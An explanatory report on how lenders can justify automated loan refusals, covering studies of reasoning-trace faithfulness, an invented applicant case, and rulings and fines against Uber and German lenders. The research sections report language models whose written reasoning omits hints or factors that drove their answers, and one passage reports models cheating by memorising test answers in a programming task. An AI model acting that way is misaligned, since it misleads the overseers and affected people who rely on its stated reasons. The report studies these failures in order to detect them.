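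OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on the reviews. The sufficiency figure is hard to believe because a model that guessed between positive and negative would recover the original answer about half the time. A rate so far below chance may mean that many altered prompts produced no usable answer and were counted as changes, which would also inflate the necessity figure. OpenAI also doesn't expose o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the test can only have covered the steps in its visible reply.

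Basu and Chakraborty's results on reviews they wrote themselves are more useful for lending. When a review combined praise and criticism, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% in three models whose answers had mostly not depended on their written steps in ordinary tasks. A loan file with a high salary and a bad payment record might have the same effect. Nearly everything in the invented file points to refusal, so the decision requires less reasoning.

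Low necessity doesn't prove that the written reasoning was unfaithful, because the model may have had several good reasons for its answer. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to reduce necessity to zero, since removing any one sentence leaves at least one route intact. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this explanation by arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would require a thousand independent routes, but their argument fails because two are enough.

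### Reasoning that continues after the model has an answer

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model while it is still writing. To do this, they train a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with two other methods at successive points in each reasoning trace. One method interrupted the model and forced it to answer. The other showed the text so far to a second model, which had to name the answer the text had reached or reply that it couldn't tell.

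The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a set of mostly factual exam questions and a harder set of graduate-level science questions. They compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model formed it.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
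|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 had an answer before it started writing, and the probe predicted that answer with over 90% confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. On a question about Python code, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed to another answer around the point where the trace mentioned a difference between two versions of the language.

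Changes of course in the text often reflected uncertainty in the model. Traces where the probe was confident throughout had less than half as many of them per step as other traces. But Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes inside the model, so an officer who reads "wait, let me reconsider" can't assume that the recommendation was in doubt at that moment.

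*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. On average, the model's internal answer and its written answer agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal answer had already stopped changing. Replacing the text of those steps barely changed accuracy.

The 61.9% probably makes the traces look worse than they are. Li and colleagues count the text as having reached the answer only once the answer appears in it, so a trace that states its conclusion at the end would score badly even if its reasons were accurate. The reasons can also be accurate when the model reaches its answer early, since it could take the missed payments into account before generating its first word and then describe that correctly. But an early answer removes one reason to trust the description, because the answer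 no longer depends on it.

Probes require access to the model's internals, and they may find information that the model isn't using. Li and colleagues therefore also removed the signal for the answer and checked whether the output changed, though only on 20 to 60 questions per setup. Probes can also miss information. In Boppana's study, simple probes that read a single point in the text did little better than chance, and only a type that combined many points worked. The most important limit for a loan applicant is that these probes predict only which answer the model will give. They might show that refusal was certain before the trace began, but not whether the missed payments or the postcode had made it certain.

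### Separating the two routes

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tries to measure separately how much the prompt affects the answer through the trace and how much it does so directly. It requires three things of a faithful trace, where P is the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer:

```
sufficiency:   H(A | C) is low        the trace is enough to predict the answer
completeness:  I(P; A | C) ≈ 0        the prompt adds nothing once the trace is known
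necessity:     A depends causally on C
```

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much the prompt still reveals about it. "Sufficiency" here is a desirable property of the whole trace, whereas Basu and Chakraborty use the word for a property of a single sentence that counts against the model. A trace that discusses only debts might be sufficient, because anyone could predict refusal from it, but it would be incomplete if the postcode in the prompt also affected the recommendation.

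One way to measure how much the prompt and the trace each influence the answer is to block the model's access to one of them while it produces the answer. Another is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text. If the sensitivity is 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer's own words, the direct route from prompt to answer accounts for 20% of the total and the trace for 60%. Some of that 20% could be harmless, for example if the model was checking the prompt for the format the lender wanted.

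The researchers tested their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of those cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%, so a good measure should rank Qwen first. The sensitivity measures ranked Qwen first, but the necessity measure that blocked the trace ranked it second, and the difference was statistically significant. A lender using only that necessity measure would have chosen the model that acknowledged the hint less often.

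### Steps that look important

An officer who reads a trace will naturally look for the sentence that decided the case. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals which sentence that was. They had small Qwen models solve maths problems, restarted each solution 50 times from every step, and counted how often it ended in the same answer. A step's importance is the change in that share:

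```
importance of a step = P(same final answer | text including the step)
                     − P(same final answer | text before the step)
```

In one geometry solution, two sentences look equally important on the page but had different effects. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

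For the smallest model without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps shifted the probability by a clear margin. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the score achievable given the measurement noise. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of the achievable score when the solution was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. The judges were models, so people might do better. Maths traces also contain many more steps than a loan recommendation. Still, when the invented trace includes the sentence "The missed payments matter most here", the lender should treat it as a claim to test.

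### Why the measures disagree

Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed a hint test by leaving out a hint that changed the answer, and replaced them with dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many of their settings, and 60% did in one, so some of these traces had affected the answer despite omitting the hint. When Du and colleagues added a misleading opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, the share of responses with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%. A trace could mention the opinion, and so pass a hint test, without any of its steps affecting the answer.

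The tests measure different properties, and a sentence can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone who has debts above 40% of income or two missed payments. An applicant has both, and the trace gives both reasons. Removing either sentence from the trace doesn't change the refusal, so neither sentence is necessary, even though both are true.

Du and colleagues describe a case where their measure gives a reasoning step no importance, even though replacing the step with a false result might change the answer. If a model always works out part of a logic problem correctly, writing that part down does not make the final answer more likely, because the model was going to write it anyway.

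A necessary step can also mean something other than what it says. The loan model might write "employment looks unstable" mainly about applicants from one district, and recommend refusal whenever it has written that. Removing the sentence changes the recommendation, so the sentence passes the test. But it reflects the applicant's postcode, and an applicant who stayed in her job for another year could get the same sentence again. In a more extreme case, which Barez and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to solve problems with the help of dots that were useful to the computation but had no meaning.

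Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate two of these properties: whether a model relies on the earlier steps that logically support each new one, and whether the steps it relies on lead to the answer. A single faithfulness score would mix up the two, because a model can faithfully follow steps that contribute nothing to the answer, or take a direct path to the answer while relying on something missing from the written steps.

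### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace explains an answer only if its reasoning is sound, it affects the answer, and it includes all the relevant causes. Truncation and similar tests check only the second condition, so a trace can pass them and still omit the factor that mattered most. Barez and colleagues add that a model asked for the square root of 144 may retrieve a memorized answer and calculate it at the same time, so its written account describes at most one of the two routes.

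Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a more favourable view in 2025. As Du and colleagues summarise it, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. METR likewise prefers to see the trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as a model's description of itself, and considers complete faithfulness in every situation a very demanding standard.

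Boppana's results support this view, since the text changed in step with DeepSeek-R1's internal answer on hard questions. But Li and colleagues found that the match in timing tended to be worst in the settings where reasoning improved accuracy most. Anthropic also reported that faithfulness in its hint experiments was lower on average for harder questions, likely because a model can copy a hinted answer however hard the question is.

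The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they want traces for different purposes. Someone checking whether a model is planning a complicated fraud needs the trace to contain the plan, while a loan applicant needs it to contain every main reason for the decision. Barez and colleagues are therefore right about the applicant's case. Emmons's condition also probably isn't met for such an easy task, which the lender can check by asking the model for recommendations without reasoning. In the invented truncation test, 70% of the recommendations stayed the same.

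### Training models to rely on their reasoning

Rewarding a model only for correct answers has had mixed effects on the faithfulness of its reasoning. Anthropic trained Claude to make more use of its reasoning on complex tasks, hoping that it would then mention hints more often. According to Boppana and colleagues, this training raised faithfulness at first but did not make the reasoning fully faithful. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady, so a provider monitoring only accuracy would not notice the decline.

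*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a more targeted method. During training, the researchers kept the rewards the same but let only the reasoning text directly adjust the model's parameters, so that the model had less opportunity to learn shortcuts from prompt to answer. On maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way was as accurate as one with ordinary training and followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed a wrong hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model's reasoning did so less and less as training went on. In a programming task, models trained with this method still cheated by memorising the test answers, but the cheating was much more often visible in their reasoning. If a lender's model trained this way counted an applicant's postcode against her, she would still be refused, but the lender would have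 a better chance of finding out why.

Liu and colleagues also report that training improved scores on their measures of faithfulness and efficiency without reducing accuracy. Barez and colleagues are less optimistic, citing earlier work in which models often went back to giving plausible but inaccurate explanations on complex problems. None of these experiments involved lending.

Changing the prompt is a poor way to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised it from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. With a drop like that, a lender would get many more wrong recommendations, and most of the reasoning still wouldn't affect them.

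### A test plan for the lender

The lender should write down what counts as a pass before testing, use the model version that handled the application, and run unaltered copies alongside the altered ones to measure chance variation. It also needs to repeat the tests on the applicant's own file.

| Test | Access needed | What a pass would let the lender tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Change a detail in the file | The file and repeated runs | This detail affected the model's recommendation |
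| Ask for a recommendation without reasoning, and see whether it changes | A model that can answer without a hidden trace | Nothing yet about her reasons, only that reasoning can affect the result |
| Remove or falsify one step in the visible reasoning | Ordinary paid access | This step affected the recommendation, though perhaps not for the reason it states |
| Truncate, paraphrase or replace the trace | The full trace, and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy | The written reasoning affected the recommendation |
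| Probes and information-flow measures | The model's internals and specialist staff | Nothing on their own, but they can support or undermine the other results |

A lender that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can run the first test, and can run the third on reasoning in the visible draft. For the rest, it generally needs an open-weight model or the provider's help. It should start with the applicant's file, because she can dispute or change her missed payments but can do nothing about a sentence in the model's reasoning trace.

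Suppose the model recommends refusal in 95 of 100 runs on her file, but in 30 of 100 when the lender removes the missed payments. Suppose also that removing the sentences about those payments from the model's reasoning has a similar effect. The lender could then write, "Your missed payments strongly affected the recommendation our software made. When we removed them from your file, it usually recommended approval." It could not write that they were the only reason, or that the model weighed them in the way its trace describes. It also could not use this result to explain the 240 points, which came from the scorecard. If the reasoning fails these tests, the lender should leave it out of the letter.

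## Giving the explanation and handling a challenge

Once the lender knows which reasons it can support, it has to put them in a letter the applicant can understand. It also has to be ready for her to dispute them.

### Two refusal letters

Here is a poor letter for the invented case:

> Thank you for your application. We used an assessment system to review your full financial profile. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria at this time, mainly because you do not have enough savings.

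It is polite and easy to read, but its only specific reason is false, because the file contains no savings figure. The applicant has nothing to check and nobody to write to. A better letter might be:

> We have refused your loan. You scored 240 points on our scorecard, and we require 300. Compared with applicants who only just passed, you lost the most points for two missed payments, followed by debts that take 45% of your income. You would have passed with no missed payments and debts that take 35% of your income, but neither change alone would have been enough. A language model also recommended refusal. When we removed the missed payments from your file, it usually recommended approval. A loan officer read the score and the model's draft before signing. We enclose the credit report that lists the missed payments. If one of those payments is not yours, or if there is something we should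 know about them, you can write to us. An employee who has not worked on your application, and who can approve the loan, will then look at it again.

| Statement in the good letter | Support |
|---|---|
| The score, the pass mark, the missed payments and the debts | Records |
| Missed payments cost her the most points | A calculation from the stored table of points, using the comparison named in the letter |
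| No missed payments and debts of 35% would have been enough | A test: rerunning the scorecard with altered inputs |
| The language model usually recommended approval without the missed payments | A test: many runs with and without them |
| The officer read the score and the draft | A record of what was on the officer's screen |
| The new reviewer can approve the loan | The lender's written rules on who may approve loans |

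The sentence about the officer may embarrass the lender, because it suggests that nobody opened the file. The lender might prefer to write that an officer "reviewed your application", but it should have the officer read the file before making that claim.

The last paragraph of the letter matters because many people don't know they can object. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

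### What people do with explanations

People sometimes accept a reason that has no content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 93% agreed after hearing "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed after hearing that the person was in a rush. With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect (24% agreed with or without it), but mentioning the rush raised agreement to 42%.

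A loan refusal is more like the 20 pages, so an applicant may read the poor letter critically. But Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted a nutrition app about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. This is weak evidence because the study had only 30 participants, split into three groups.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment on loan approvals, with 267 participants. Explanations improved participants' view of how fairly they had been informed, and a way to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. But they measured perceptions, which a false explanation might improve as much as a true one. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have used the explanation to find a mistake.

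Technical output does not seem to help lay readers much. Górski cites research in which people given output from tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it. Some of this output highlighted the passages of text most relevant to the system's decision. Lawyers found this format alien because they are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

Explanations also affect the employees who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large errors. The researchers suspected that information overload made the errors harder to notice.

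Explanations from language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

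Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims, some with a search engine and others with explanations from a language model. People given explanations were faster than those using the search engine and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but accuracy was still not significantly better than with the search engine. An officer who asks a model for the best reasons to lend and to refuse should therefore still read the file.

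Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this in five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes that people solved with an AI's help. People followed wrong answers less often when an explanation made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze alone. For a loan officer, a link to the line in the credit report probably helps more than a paragraph about the applicant's risk profile, though the studies didn't test loan officers handling real applications, who have more experience but also more files to get through.

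### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

Górski thinks technical explanations are often "regulatory fiction", because the organisation complies on paper but the consumer learns nothing useful. He argues that explanation tools were built for developers, who use them to find bugs, rather than for consumers.

Górski's alternative is a justification like the one people expect from a judge. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a Polish court that consults an expert. Courts there rarely depart from expert opinions, but they aren't bound by them, and a judge can't simply write that the expert decided the case. On this view, the bank can't just point to the score either. He finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, whose right to an explanation goes beyond the system's logic. He adds that to contest a decision, consumers need arguments they can challenge.

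The lender might justify its decision to the invented applicant by saying that her debts take 45% of her income, that its lending policy treats anything above 40% as a warning sign, and that it therefore considers another loan too risky. She could dispute any part of that, but could do much less with a list of SHAP values.

But the lender could write the same justification if the language model had recommended refusal because of her postcode. Górski makes a comparison with judges, noting that personal bias and intuition can affect a judge's decision while the judgment presents reasons based on legal sources. A refused applicant would want to know about the kind of bias that such a judgment leaves out.

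We accept a justification alone from judges partly because nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with a different postcode. A lender can rerun a model with a different postcode, so it has less excuse for offering only a justification. Górski himself mentions the American case of *Loomis*, in which the courts accepted that the COMPAS risk tool was a trade secret, given that there was a separate rationale for the decision. That rationale made it easier to leave the tool unexplained.

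Górski also suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that the models can invent facts, and proposes adding logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. Those rules would help only if they matched what the system does, and someone would have to test that.

A sensible law would require both kinds of account. The lender's justification should rely only on factors that affected the refusal, and it should include every main factor, even an embarrassing one. Górski's argument still matters because a faithful explanation can describe an indefensible rule. If the lender admits that it refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, it should also have to explain why it considers that reason acceptable.

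### Handling a challenge

Suppose the applicant replies that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, and that she missed the other while in hospital. The first objection is that the record is wrong, while the second accepts the record but disputes what the lender concluded from it. Kerry Thornhill makes the same distinction between correcting data and questioning an inference or a score in a comment Contestability published on Colorado's draft rules. A lender with only a form for data corrections would have no way to deal with the hospital stay.

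Thornhill also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Here, the lender could wait until it has answered the applicant before reporting the refusal to any shared database.

To correct the data, the lender asks the credit agency to confirm the error and saves a corrected file, keeping the original so that it can still reconstruct the refusal. The agency has to correct its own record too, or the next lender will make the same mistake.

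The lender should rerun the decision on the scorecard version from the day of the refusal to find out what difference the error made. If it has changed the scorecard since, it should also run the current version to see whether she would qualify now. Suppose the old version gives 55 points for one missed payment and 30 for two. Her score would rise from 240 to 265, and she would still be refused.

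However, the main reason is now her debts. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 20 points behind on debts and 5 behind on missed payments. If the lender checked only whether she passed, her letter would still give the wrong main reason. The lender also has to rerun the language model many times on the corrected file, because the officer relied on the model's draft.

**A person should review it.** The scorecard has no place for the hospital stay, so rerunning it can't take the stay into account. The reviewer therefore needs the power to approve an application that scores below 300 points. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. Given the experiments on overreliance, the reviewer should probably read the file and the hospital letter before reading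 the language model's draft.

**Record what the reviewer considered.** Thornhill asks for records made at the time, since an account written after a complaint may only be a justification. For this review, the record could be as short as this:

```
objections:  one missed payment is not hers
             she missed the other while in hospital
correction:  credit agency confirmed the first point
rerun:       original scorecard, corrected file: 265 points
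             with no missed payments: 290 points
read:        application, corrected credit report, hospital letter
not read:    language model's draft
decision:    refusal upheld
reason:      I disregarded the remaining missed payment.
             Debts still take 45% of income.
```

The lender then sends her a new letter that gives the corrected score and the reviewer's reasons separately. Thornhill recommends this separation because the factors behind a system's output can differ from an institution's reasons for acting on it. The applicant may disagree with the reviewer, but she now knows that her debts are the only obstacle to approval.

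### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Courts and regulators have examined several cases in which companies handled explanations and challenges badly. In the best-known example, London drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands with a trade union's help. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases on 4 April 2023.

In one case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software only detected possible fraud and that two members of its risk team made the final decision under internal protocols. The lower court had accepted that humans were involved, but the appeal court wanted to know what they had actually done. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw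 no evidence that Uber had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber had also sent him a message describing his alleged behaviour, while the messages to the other three drivers lacked specific details. An organisation that talks to the person therefore has a much better defence than one that only describes its review procedure.

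The drivers also wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors in each automated decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Metikoš interprets this as a duty to explain the decision itself, while Górski reads the same wording more narrowly, as requiring only the weights that apply across all cases.

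The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. But it held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš regrets this limit because software can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

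The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties to drivers it had dismissed, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Fines for unexplained credit-card refusals

Two German regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros in 2023. The bank had refused to give a customer comprehensible reasons for rejecting the application, according to the commissioner's press release, BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and reports that the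 customer had a good credit history and a high income.

The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", as quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Górski considers the Berlin authority the first to require a justification. Kamp's statement fits his view, although she added that people must be able to understand the automated decision itself.

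Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company 492,000 euros (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company had refused several customers with good credit, then did not give them enough information when they asked why. The regulator reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve its process, and the company accepted the fine.

Regulators can also stop the processing. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had used unlawful automated scoring that led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The authority restricted the processing immediately and ordered both companies to disclose information, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

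### The 825-million-euro Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions about people's work came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French regulator in 2020. It covers events from 2018 to 2022.

According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR, and told them too little about automated decision-making, contrary to Article 13. Its software temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that helped to analyse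 the evidence, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber disputes this. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land estimates that the fine is about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover, below the maximum of 4%.

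Uber has appealed, and according to the EDPB's summary of 8 October, there is no final judicial decision yet. The appeal may depend partly on records. If employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, Uber should be able to produce evidence of what they looked at and when.

### Whether anyone tested the explanations

The authorities mostly checked whether human review or adequate information was missing. The Amsterdam court looked for evidence of human review. The Berlin and Hamburg regulators found that customers who asked for reasons had not received adequate ones. The Dutch authority found no human involvement and too little information. None of the announcements or accounts of these cases mentions anyone testing whether a stated reason was true by changing a customer's income or a driver's ratings and running the software again.

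They could decide these cases without such a test, because a company that gives no proper reasons has broken the rules whatever its software did. But a bank could now avoid the failing that led to the German fines by having a language model write every refused customer a clear and specific letter. If the reasons in the letters were false, a regulator that checked only whether customers had received an understandable answer would find nothing wrong.

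The German complaints also came from customers with good credit, who had reason to be suspicious, like CK in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. The invented applicant has heavy debts and two missed payments on her file. If the lender blamed her debts when the real cause was her postcode, she would probably believe it and never complain. To catch this, a regulator would have to choose refusals like hers at random, obtain the stored files and model versions, and test the stated reasons itself.
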